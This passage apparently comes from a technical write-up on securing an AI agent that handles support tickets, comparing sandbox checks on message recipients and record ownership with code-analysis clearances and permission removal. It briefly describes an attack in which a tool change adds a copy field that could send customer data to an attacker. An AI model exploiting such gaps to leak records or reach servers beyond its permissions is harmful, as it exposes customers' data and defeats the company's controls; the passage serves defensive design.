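Sandboxes could check that every message goes to the ticket's owner and that every record belongs to that person. Once a code analysis confirms that no call can bypass these checks, the audit can clear the flag. In the dangerous case, the company could add the record check to its own record tool even if the supplier offers no narrower permission, but this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the record server. The company would have to write both checks itself, because the Brown prototype handles only files and network domains.

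None of these techniques can resolve the flag on the courier arrangement, because that depends on the company's approval. Removing one permission at a time could still show that the agent can arrange a collection without access to payment histories.

The techniques also differ in how they handle changes to a tool. If a developer added the copy field, a clearance based on the old code would be wrong, but a sandbox that checks every address on a message would still stop the agent from sending the attacker a copy.
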